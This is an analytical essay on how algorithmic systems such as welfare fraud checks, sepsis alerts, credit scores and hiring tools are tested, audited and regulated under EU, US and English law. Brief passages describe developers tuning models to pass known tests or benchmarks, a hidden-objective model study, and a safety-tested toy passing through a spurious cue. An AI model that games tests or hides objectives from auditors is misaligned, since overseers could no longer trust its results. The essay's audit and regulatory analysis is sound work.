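A randomised trial would have answered Amsterdam's question more directly. The city could have randomly assigned each application to Smart Check or a caseworker for screening, then compared how many investigations each led to, how many of those found a real problem, and how long honest applicants waited for their money. With random assignment, any difference too large to be chance would be due to the screening. The trial would have tested the whole procedure, including how investigators responded to the model's flags. It would also have had to use the procedure the city meant to keep. HMRC's pilot used experienced staff, so its promising results were little help in predicting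 how a rollout with temporary staff would go.

Such trials are rare. *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice*, an editorial introducing a collection of medical papers, notes that most of the papers don't include prospective trials, and most don't include shadow testing, in which a model makes predictions on live cases but nobody acts on the predictions.

One obstacle to a trial is the number of patients it needs. About 10% of the sepsis patients in the four health systems died in hospital. A trial would need about 13,500 sepsis patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 9% at the usual 5% significance level, and the four systems had 7,401 in total. Wong and colleagues did not set out to measure deaths, and they say the model's effect on deaths still needs research. A trial can be smaller if it measures something that changes more readily,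 such as how soon patients get antibiotics, but someone still has to show that the improvement saves lives.

### Monitoring after launch

Even a good trial shows only how a system performed during the trial. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* calls validation a snapshot and proposes prequential testing, which records each prediction when the system makes it and compares it with the outcome once the outcome is known.

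The welfare agency could do this by investigating 25 randomly chosen flagged claimants every month and reviewing the rule after any month in which it found no fraud. In world A, the chance of finding no fraud in a month is 0.85²⁵, or 1.7%, so the agency would get a false alarm about once every five years. If fraudsters learned about the rule and world A turned into world B, the chance would rise to 0.98²⁵, or 60%, and the agency would usually notice within two months.

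In medicine, at least, few organisations do anything like this. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, nobody systematically re-evaluates most of the clinical AI tools in use. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding by Dolin and colleagues that only about 9% of the healthcare AI models approved by the US Food and Drug Administration had plans for monitoring after launch.

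Monitoring is harder when people act on the predictions. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, point out that clinicians respond to a warning by trying to prevent the event it predicts. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, of whom 30 would have fallen ill, and treatment protects 20 of them. The hospital will record 10 illnesses and 90 apparent false alarms, so the model will look less accurate because treatment worked. In the 2026 sepsis evaluation, by contrast, alerts may have made the model look more accurate than it was, by prompting doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify infections.

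A hospital could avoid both problems by hiding the alerts for a random group of patients, but few would want to once doctors relied on them. This is why the four health systems decided against testing the two sepsis models silently. A silent test is much easier to run before launch. Fraud checks have less of this problem because an investigator looks into what a claimant has already done.

### What an auditor needs access to

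Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several levels of access. Each makes different tests possible.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs the auditor chooses | Stability tests, and outcome tests if the auditor has cases with known outcomes |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer | More efficient searches for failures |
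| White-box | All the model's internals, and the ability to retrain it | Thorough searches for rare or hidden failures, and study of how the model works |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, data, the developer's own test results and details of use | Review of code and data, and tests aimed at known weaknesses |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least black-box access, because this gives concrete evidence about the particular system being audited. Casper and colleagues think a rigorous audit requires more than black-box access. A developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Casper and colleagues want auditors to state what access they had, so that readers can judge how much weight to give a clean result.

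Newer work suggests that the right level of access depends on the question. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of a model's internals these auditors could see, how many queries they could make, and how large they were. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than a better view of the internals in estimating the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. But a view of the internals was decisive in detecting whether a developer had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. The models in both tasks were small and trained for the purpose, so the exact trade-offs may not hold for a commercial product. Still, a regulator that trusts the answers it gets should probably ask for more data before it asks for the model's weights.

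Even full access to a model does not show an auditor who committed fraud. An outcome test requires the deployer's case records, which often arrive with details removed because of privacy rules. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (*Access Denied*, 2025) simulated audits of models that predict reoffending and healthcare coverage. They found that removing or anonymising data could greatly increase the audits' errors, even in a simple comparison between groups.

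Amsterdam kept the applicants' data private by running the journalists' tests on its own computers and sharing only the totals with the journalists. But they had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

### Whether a test needs a theory

All these methods draw conclusions about untested cases from tested ones. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is impossible for deep learning, the technology behind today's language models. If this is right, regulators have a better reason to demand explanations than any considered so far.

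They hold that a test predicts future performance only if a causal theory links the two. A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h will also protect them at 30, because force is mass times acceleration and a slower crash involves less deceleration. Researchers choose patients for drug trials by traits that are important in pharmacology, such as weight. No such theory exists for a deep learning model, which finds its own patterns and stores them in billions of numbers that people can't interpret. Their example is a talking toy that has to refuse dangerous requests. If every dangerous request in the safety test contains the word "help" and no safe one does, the toy can pass by refusing any request that contains it. It may then answer a child who says "provide instructions for building a bomb". They conclude that no benchmark, however large, can show how a model will behave in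 future, and that people should oversee every high-risk use regardless of test scores.

An explanation that revealed the toy's reliance on "help" would expose a fault that the test had missed. But so would a better test. If an auditor draws n cases at random from those a system handles, the error rate in the sample, p̂, will probably be close to the true rate, p. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance that they differ by t or more:

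P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

If a test uses 1,000 randomly sampled cases, the chance that the system's failure rate in the test differs from its rate in use by five percentage points or more is at most 1.4%. This limit is the same for any model, whether a points rule or a neural network. The toy's safety test went wrong because someone made up the requests instead of sampling them. On a random sample of children's real requests, the toy would fail about as often as it does in use.

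Stanovsky and colleagues answer a similar objection by pointing out that developers adjust their models until they pass, so the models come to fit the benchmark. This is a serious problem for any fixed test, but an auditor can avoid it by drawing new cases each time or by recording predictions before the outcomes exist, as in prequential testing.

Their argument is much stronger where sampling is weak, such as in detecting rare failures. If the toy handles 1,000 random requests without a dangerous answer, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 dangerous answers in a million requests. Random samples also provide little evidence about what happens when people deliberately search for weaknesses. And a sample supports conclusions only about the population it came from. Monitoring will eventually reveal that the population has changed, but by then the system may have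 harmed people. Engineers can use a crash test at one speed to predict results at speeds they never tried, but sampling doesn't allow such predictions. To predict how a credit model will perform in a kind of recession that hasn't happened yet, a regulator needs a theory of why people repay.

An explanation of the model provides only part of such a theory. It can show that a credit model relies on home-equity lines, but not whether people who have them will still repay when house prices fall. Tests are also needed when humans oversee the system, because someone has to check whether the overseers catch mistakes. Michigan's agency reversed 44% of the fraud findings that had involved an investigator.

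Knowing why a system performs as it does also helps people decide what to test. Wong and colleagues think the new sepsis model is probably better at recognising patients who arrive with sepsis than those who develop it in hospital, because it did better at sites where more cases began in the emergency department. They inferred this by comparing hospitals, without looking inside the model. A hospital with many long-stay patients could therefore expect worse results than the published average and test the model on those patients first.

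## What the law lets regulators demand

To find out whether a system works, a regulator usually needs records that only the provider or deployer has. Many laws entitle people to an explanation of a decision, but fewer oblige anyone to show that the system performs well. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides for explanations, and the AI Act provides for both explanations and evidence of performance. US federal agencies have issued guidance to banks on comparing model outputs with outcomes, but it isn't binding. New York City requires employers to have their hiring tools audited for bias, but not for whether the tools pick good employees.

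| Law or guidance | Explanation | Evidence of performance | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | How a company used a person's data to reach an automated decision | None under the right of access | In force |
| EU AI Act | The system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements | An appropriate level of accuracy, with declared figures | Accuracy duty starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
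| US guidance SR 26-2 | Interpretability measures, as one way to check a model's design | Comparison of outputs with real outcomes | In effect but not binding |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Notice that an employer uses a tool | Selection rates by race and sex only | In force, with weak enforcement |

A regulator's power to obtain evidence also does not oblige anyone to create it. A regulator with the right to see every check Idaho had made on its care budgets would not have learned how many budgets were too low, because the state never counted them.

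### A refused phone contract in Austria

The main European ruling on explanations is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract that cost €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The judgment recounts her attempts to find out why.

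Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when software alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. Austria's data protection authority ordered a company to give this information to a woman known as CK. The company replied that its method was a trade secret, but in 2019 a federal court found that it had broken the law. The company had sent her a score and told her that it gave certain socio-demographic facts about her equal weight. Vienna's city council then declined to enforce the ruling, saying that the company had already disclosed enough.

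CK went to court again, and the Vienna judges saw signs that the company's information was false. The score it had sent her showed very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal implied that she couldn't afford €10 a month. An expert advised the court that the company should disclose the data it had used, the formula, the value it had given to each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this.

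The Court of Justice ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, however complicated they were. A formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. The court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. If the company did produce two conflicting assessments, it would also have to explain the difference.

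Companies can no longer end such a dispute by claiming a trade secret, as Idaho's lawyers tried to do. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, a company must give the material it claims is protected to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data.

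The words "actually applied" in effect require explanations to be faithful. CK could not check this herself, because her one result would fit many different rules. An authority with the formula and the expert's list, including the data behind each score, could run the cases through the formula and see whether the results matched. A match would show only that the company had described its scoring correctly. The authority still could not tell whether the scores predicted who would pay their phone bills, because the list would not record who had paid.

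Data protection authorities can ask for more than the customer can. Article 58 of the GDPR gives them access to all the information they need for their tasks, which might include a company's records of how its predictions turned out. But CK's right of access does not oblige the company to keep such records or to test its scores.

### Explanation and accuracy in the AI Act

The AI Act, which took effect in stages from 2024, has separate articles on explanation and performance for high-risk systems. Annex III lists uses that make a system high-risk, including credit scoring, hiring and decisions about public benefits. Other systems are high-risk because they are part of products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices.

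Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation for nearly all the uses in Annex III. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, they can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right also covers decisions that an official makes based on a system's output, so a refusal signed by a loan officer would count.

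Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. A commentary published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, argues that the article may have limited practical effect because the GDPR right overshadows it and it covers only high-risk systems. The deployer has to give the explanation, even if it bought the model from another company. A bank that bought its model might therefore be able to say only that the applicant's score was low and that the loan officer relied on it.

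Article 15 of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle. Robustness here means coping with errors and faults. Providers must state the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. If a system keeps learning after launch, its developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs affect its later inputs. A fraud model could cause this problem by learning only from investigations it had triggered.

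When a developer declares an accuracy figure, others can test it. Epic had published figures for its first sepsis model, so the University of Michigan could show how far the model fell short of them. If Epic had supplied only a list of the features behind each alert, hospitals would have had no accuracy claim to check.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy but does not define one, so it is hard to say how demanding the article will be. It leaves the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways to measure performance. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal problems in the article's robustness and cybersecurity requirements.

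A provider can also meet its declared accuracy while predicting the wrong thing, such as health costs instead of health needs. Article 15 therefore addresses predictive performance better than it addresses construct validity. It does not require evidence that decisions made with the system are better than decisions made without it.

### Delays and old systems

The accuracy duty does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems in products under Annex I. The lawmakers cited delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national arrangements for supervising and assessing systems.

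The amendments did not postpone the part of the Act that contains the right to an explanation. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the right's start date as 2 August 2026. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, a law firm's summary of the amendments, gives the same date for provisions that did not yet apply and had not been given a later date. On paper, people will therefore have a right to explanations of high-risk decisions 16 months before anyone has to meet the accuracy requirement. It is unclear how much they can do with that right in the meantime, because the rules for classifying systems as high-risk were also postponed.

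Many existing systems may never have to meet the requirement. If a high-risk system is already on the market or in use when the requirements start, the Act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. But a private lender could keep using an unverified model indefinitely without coming under Article 15, as long as it did not significantly change the design. This gives the lender a reason not to replace a bad model with a better one.

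### Documents first, source code last

National market surveillance authorities, which check that products comply with EU rules, enforce most of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. For banks, the authority is normally their financial supervisor. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, providers must give these authorities full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test it, where relevant and necessary for the authority's work. Authorities can get this access remotely, for example through an interface that lets one program query another.

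Under Article 74(13), an authority can get access to a high-risk system's source code only if it makes a reasoned request and meets two conditions. It must need the code to assess whether the system meets the requirements for high-risk systems. It must also have exhausted the tests and audits based on the provider's data and documentation, or have found them insufficient.

This order would suit most of the faults described earlier. Idaho's worst problems were in its data, and Amsterdam's training labels were a sign that Smart Check would flag too many people. An inspector could detect even a coding fault like OxRec's from a few worked cases, and would need the code mainly to locate it.

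The order fits language models less well. Article 74(13) mentions source code but not a model's weights. In the experiment with a hidden objective, the three teams that succeeded had both the weights and the training data. An authority investigating a similar model might have to argue about which paragraph, if any, gives it a right to the weights.

The more serious gap is in outcome data. Article 74(12) covers data that providers used in development, but deployers usually hold the records that show whether predictions came true, such as a bank's repayment records or a hospital's records of which patients developed sepsis. An older EU law on market surveillance, which the Act extends to everyone it regulates, gives authorities general powers that may let them obtain these records. Article 72 should also help because it requires providers to monitor their systems after launch according to a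 plan. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for these plans.

Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, have a separate procedure under Article 77. The original Act let them request a system's documentation directly, but under the Omnibus they must go through the market surveillance authority, which must ask the provider or deployer for the material if necessary. They can still make a reasoned request for technical testing when the documents don't show whether someone has violated fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Article 77* page. The authority must arrange the tests within a reasonable time and closely involve the body that asked for them.

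An equality regulator could use this power to investigate a system like Smart Check, whose error rates differed between Dutch citizens and other applicants. But the regulator must suspect a violation of rights, and poor performance alone may not be one. Suppose a welfare agency's address rule works no better than random selection and flags every group at the same rate. The regulator might have no grounds to request a test, even though the rule subjects hundreds of innocent people to pointless investigations.

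The Omnibus makes the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the sole enforcer for some systems. These include systems built on a general-purpose model made by the same company, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and some financial services. The AI Office can order companies to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems". It can also make them keep data, appoint outside auditors, and fine companies that answer its requests with misleading information. Combining access with explanations is sensible because the office can use its access to test what a company tells it.

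### Guidance for American banks

American bank regulators describe evidence of performance in much more detail than Article 15 does. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued joint guidance on the risks of using models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) (SR 26-2) replaced SR 11-7, from 2011. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

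SR 26-2 divides validation into three parts:

- **Conceptual soundness** concerns the model's design. Reviewers examine its assumptions, its data and the tests that its developers ran. For some models they can evaluate the underlying theory. For others, the agencies suggest that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical, so a bank can use explanations here but doesn't have to.
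- **Outcomes analysis** compares the model's outputs with what happened. A bank might check old predictions of default against the loans' actual results. If the errors persistently exceed the bank's own limits, it may need to adjust or rebuild the model.
- **Ongoing monitoring** looks at whether the model still performs as expected when customers, products or markets change.

The earlier credit model, which wrongly counted home-equity credit lines against people, shows how these parts can work together. With approval at 60%, the lender accepted only people who had never defaulted and had no credit line. The model predicted that 63% of them would repay, but the true figure was 57%. Over 1,000 loans, a six-point gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance, so outcomes analysis would show that something was wrong.

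A lender had turned away every applicant with a credit line, including a group of whom 67% would have repaid, so it had no repayment records for them. An interpretability measure would reveal that the model counted credit lines against applicants. Benchmarking might find another model that counted credit lines in their favour. Neither finding would prove which model was right, but the lender would then know which applicants to try lending to.

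A bank that follows the guidance has less reason to worry about people it wrongly refused than about loans that went bad. The agencies define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and a refused applicant's loss does not appear in the bank's accounts. The bank also loses some profit when it refuses someone who would have repaid, but it may never find out.

The agencies apply the same principles to models that banks buy. They accept that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods, but they still consider validating the product part of sound practice. The bank can also compare the model's predictions with its own customers' outcomes without access to what the vendor withholds.

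SR 26-2 also covers models used before they have been validated. Validation generally comes before first use, but the agencies accept that "an urgent business need" may lead a bank to start using a model earlier. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the relevant people about them, and choose suitable controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. This at least requires the bank to recognise that it hasn't finished validating the model. But the agencies set no deadline for completing the validation, so a temporary exception could last a long time.

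The agencies exclude generative AI, which produces content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, from the guidance because the technology is new and changing quickly. They say a bank's general risk management should determine the controls for these systems. A bank that used a language model to score loan applications would therefore find nothing specific in the guidance on how to validate it, although the guidance still covers gradient-boosted trees. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin announcing the guidance, says the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

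The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. It therefore might not cover a lender that had made up the points in its scoring rule, or a bank that used fixed rules like those in Michigan's MiDAS.

Banks are free to disregard SR 26-2, which is its main weakness. The agencies say that failing to comply "will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act against a bank if poor management of its models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. An examiner who learns that a bank has never compared its scores with repayments would have to link that failure to such a violation or practice before acting.

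### Accepting less explanation for better performance

Financial supervisors also have to decide what to do about a model that predicts well but that nobody can fully explain. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues discuss this in a 2025 paper from the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that advises supervisors. They first argue for requiring explanations, because neither a firm nor its supervisor can critically assess results that nobody understands. An insurer might charge too little for certain risks, or a lender might discriminate unlawfully, without anyone noticing. They add that a supervisor is unlikely to trust such results.

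These are good reasons for a supervisor to want explanations, but they don't show that explanations are always necessary. If an insurer charges too little, its claims will eventually exceed its forecasts. A supervisor can detect this by comparing the two, though an explanation might reveal the problem before the insurer loses money.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also notice that existing guidelines make explanations most important for the models that are hardest to explain. Firms must examine their riskiest models most closely, and a model that is hard to explain counts as riskier. One solution comes from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, which says that a bought model is unfit for purpose if the firm doesn't fully understand it.

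Pérez-Cruz and colleagues prefer to allow some such models, because a strict rule could stop banks from using the ones that manage risk best. Developers would first have to justify a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones in a variety of scenarios. Supervisors could then allow a model that fell somewhat short of explainability standards if it performed "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler models.

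The firm would also need safeguards, such as frequent stability tests, some run by outsiders, and monitoring of outputs, stricter control of data and more human oversight. Automatic "circuit breakers" could halt the model in extreme conditions. Where a failure could seriously harm the firm or its customers, the firm might have to be ready to stop using the model as soon as someone found a relevant flaw.

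They are more cautious about models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold against losses, and suggest allowing complex ones only for certain kinds of risk or putting a stricter floor under the results. A floor limits the damage from a bad model even if the supervisor can't tell it is bad. For example, if a standard method requires £100 million of capital and the floor is 80%, a bank whose own model produced a figure of £50 million would still have to hold £80 million.

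This is much better than accepting an explanation instead of evidence of performance. Epic's second sepsis model was harder to explain than the first, but hospitals had good reason to prefer it because it predicted better. The exchange depends, however, on a good comparison of performance. Smart Check also did better than caseworkers in internal tests, but the advantage disappeared in live use. Before granting an exception, a supervisor should ask for results on new cases from the firm's own customers, which stability tests can't replace. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also cite a contrary view, from Canada's banking regulator and the Global Risk Institute, that complex models may not always be more accurate.

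American policy has since loosened its expectations for explanations without adopting this exchange. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2021 OCC handbook that required a bank to determine whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its use. The OCC withdrew that handbook when it issued the new guidance. SR 26-2 treats interpretability measures as optional and doesn't require a bank that omits them to prove better performance.

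### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an outside audit of hiring tools, but the audit does not cover whether the tools work. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, according to CIO Dive. Employers that use an automated tool to make employment decisions must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the audit, and tell candidates that they use the tool, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

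*Null Compliance* (2024) notes that these audits measure only disparate impact, meaning differences in a tool's results for people of different races and genders. An auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate for the group with the highest one. As a rule of thumb, American employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

If 600 men and 400 women apply for jobs and a tool selects a fifth of them at random, it will pick about 120 men and 80 women. That is 20% of each group, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is about 1, the best possible result. A second tool that picks 120 men and 60 women selects 20% of the men and 15% of the women, for a ratio of 0.75, which is a warning sign. Yet the first tool is useless for identifying capable employees, while the second might be good or bad at it. To measure how well a tool identifies capable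 employees, the auditor would need to know how people performed after they were hired.

The two personality products that Rhea and colleagues tested could also pass such an audit. They could give the same applicant very different scores from a résumé and a LinkedIn profile, yet treat men and women the same on average. An audit for bias is still worth having, but an employer that publishes a good result has not shown that its tool is any better than choosing applicants at random.

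Few employers seem to publish audit reports or notices to candidates. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a study in which students checked the websites of 391 employers, 267 of which had open jobs covered by the city's rules. Among those 267, the researchers found 14 reports and 12 notices. They spent at most half an hour on each employer, so they may have missed some documents, although they asked employers to correct mistakes.

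The missing audits do not prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use such tools. Others may rely on a gap that Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes NYC’s AI Bias Audit Law* describes. The law covers a tool only if it plays a predominant role in decisions, so an employer can avoid the audit requirement by having managers play that role. An outsider who finds no audit on a company's website can't tell which explanation is true.

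The city's enforcement agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, has had the same difficulty. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of its work in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and checked compliance. According to a statement from the Comptroller, reproduced by the local news site 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble finding violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or publish audits.

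The Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide. The department had found one. The city has promised improvements, which could lead more employers to publish their selection rates. To learn whether the tools choose people who do the job well, the city would have to change what the audits measure.

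## What to decide when proof is missing

Regulators often have to make decisions about a system before anyone has checked whether it works. Raji and colleagues say that a product's costs and benefits are worth weighing if it works, but that a product that doesn't work doesn't deserve its place on the market. An unverified system could be either kind, so how regulators treat it depends on the default, the rule that applies until someone proves whether the system works.

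### Three defaults

A regulator can allow a system until someone shows a fault. The best argument for this is that most office software has never been formally validated, and requiring validation for every spreadsheet would stop a lot of harmless work. Decisions made without the system may also be bad. Amsterdam's caseworkers, for example, made biased mistakes when they worked without a model. But if the system is bad, the people it wrongly flags or refuses are harmed by its errors and also have to find the fault, usually without access to the system.

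A regulator can refuse a system until its provider shows that it works. Providers can usually test their products more cheaply than anyone else, and they have a strong reason to do so if they can't sell them otherwise. If the regulator allows untested products, providers have less reason to test, because a test might reveal a fault and they can sell without testing. But refusing can harm people whom a good system would have helped, such as a patient whose sepsis a better model would have caught. These people rarely complain, because they don't know that the system would have helped them.

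A regulator can compromise by allowing limited use while the deployer gathers evidence. This makes most sense when the evidence can come only from the place of use, as with HMRC's travel data or a hospital's own patients. Errors can still harm people in the trial, but fewer people are exposed to them. The main danger is that the trial never ends. American bank guidance, for instance, sets no deadline for validating a model that a bank has started using early. A regulator should decide at the start how many people the trial may affect, when it ends and what result would count as failure. It should also say that use will stop if the evidence doesn't arrive, since otherwise the deployer has little reason to collect it.

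### The English presumption about computers

Since 2000, criminal courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Before then, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, quoted in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), let people rely on a computer-produced document only if they could show that the computer had been working properly, or that any malfunction had not affected the document. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section without replacing it. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* calls the current presumption questionable from the start, because the Law Commission had based it on incorrect conclusions.

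If a defendant produces such evidence, the prosecution must prove that the computer was reliable. *The presumption that computers are reliable*, an article in the barristers' magazine Counsel, says that the threshold for the defendant's evidence is low in principle. But defendants are unlikely to have it without access to the computer system, according to Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill*.

The Post Office's Horizon accounting system showed how much damage this could do. Subpostmasters, who run local branches, kept their accounts on Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied. When Horizon recorded more money than a branch held, the Post Office often accused the subpostmaster of theft or false accounting, and it brought most of the prosecutions itself. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people based on Horizon's data. In December 2019, the High Court found in *Bates v Post Office*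 that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls many times.

Horizon's records could explain each shortfall, because they listed the transactions that added up to the missing sum. The addition might be correct even if a bug had created one of the transactions.

Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, went on trial for theft in 2010. Her lawyers had asked for more of Horizon's records but did not get enough to show what had gone wrong. A Fujitsu engineer gave evidence for the prosecution. The jury convicted her, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

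The presumption was only one cause of these convictions. The Court of Appeal based its 2021 decision largely on the Post Office's failure to investigate Horizon's problems and disclose them to defendants. Proper disclosure might have prevented many of the convictions even under the presumption. Bringing back section 69 might not have been enough, because a burden of proof does little good if a provider can meet it with an assurance, such as a Fujitsu witness's word that the system was working.

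The usual reliability of computers is also a poor reason to presume they were right in the cases that reach court. Suppose that in every 1,000 branch accounts, one shows a false shortfall caused by a software error and another shows a real shortfall caused by theft. Horizon would be right about 99.9% of accounts, but half of the shortfalls would be false. The Post Office prosecuted people because of shortfalls, so the 99.9% figure would be almost no help in judging whether a particular defendant was guilty.

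### Reform in 2026

Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption. It proposed that any reform apply only to evidence generated by software, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of fraud detection programs. The reform would not cover text messages, photographs or breathalyser readings.

The government worried mainly about delay. Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* records a former minister arguing that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent, so changing the burden of proof could impede prosecutors. Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords, replied that evidence used so widely should not be above the law.

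An amendment that the Lords debated in March 2026 would have met much of the government's concern. Its text, in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), removed the presumption but still let courts admit computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge. Courts would have had to be reasonably satisfied that any other computer evidence was reliable. Prosecutors could therefore have kept using most routine records without calling an expert.

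Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment after discussions with the minister. Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the subpostmasters, expected the government to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. He said this would leave in place "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable". According to Parallel Parliament, Kidron asked how someone harmed by a glitch could make their case without proper access to the system. Removing the presumption would not solve that problem, because a defendant would still need some basis for a challenge.

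The bill became law on 29 April 2026 (Westminster Brief, *Victims and Courts Act 2026*, 2026). Two days later, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee (2026) had on its agenda rules to encourage compliance with existing conditions for admitting computer and hearsay evidence. Such rules could make prosecutors disclose more, but they probably can't abolish the presumption about computers, which is common law. In June the committee agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence was admissible, because that was a matter for the common law.

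Other countries require more. Arbuthnot told the Lords that, according to a letter from the minister, German systems must meet formal test protocols before courts can rely on their output, and French digital evidence must be shown to be reliable and unaltered. American federal courts may eventually do something similar. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) identifies a gap in the rules for machine output that would have to pass a reliability test if a human expert presented it. The committee drafted a rule to close this gap, but in May 2026 it revised the draft and postponed it for further study.

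### Making the provider prove it

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) puts the burden of proof on the seller. A company that advertises how well its product performs must have a reasonable basis for the claim before making it. How much evidence the company needs depends partly on the consequences of a false claim and the cost of getting the evidence.

In April 2025 the FTC announced a case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, independent testing found it 53% accurate on general-purpose text, and the developers had trained the model to classify academic writing. The final order in August 2025 forbids Workado from making claims about the effectiveness of such products without competent and reliable evidence.

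The FTC did not have to explain how the detector worked or why it failed. But the order restricts what Workado says about its products and still lets Workado sell them. A provider that makes no claims about accuracy has nothing to substantiate, so this rule works best alongside one that requires providers to state their accuracy, as Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will. The FTC's rule also mainly protects customers, such as a teacher misled into buying a bad detector, though a student falsely accused of cheating because of it has more to lose.

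The EU's new Product Liability Directive helps some people harmed by products. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. A claimant normally has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. If she presents enough facts to make her case plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the company can try to rebut this. This is much fairer than how Michigan's MiDAS treated unanswered questionnaires, because the company knows that a court has ordered it to disclose the evidence.

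The presumption applies only to evidence the company has, so a developer that never tested its product does not trigger it by failing to produce test results. A claimant may still succeed in other ways. For example, a court must presume a defect if she shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, she may need to show only that a defect is likely.

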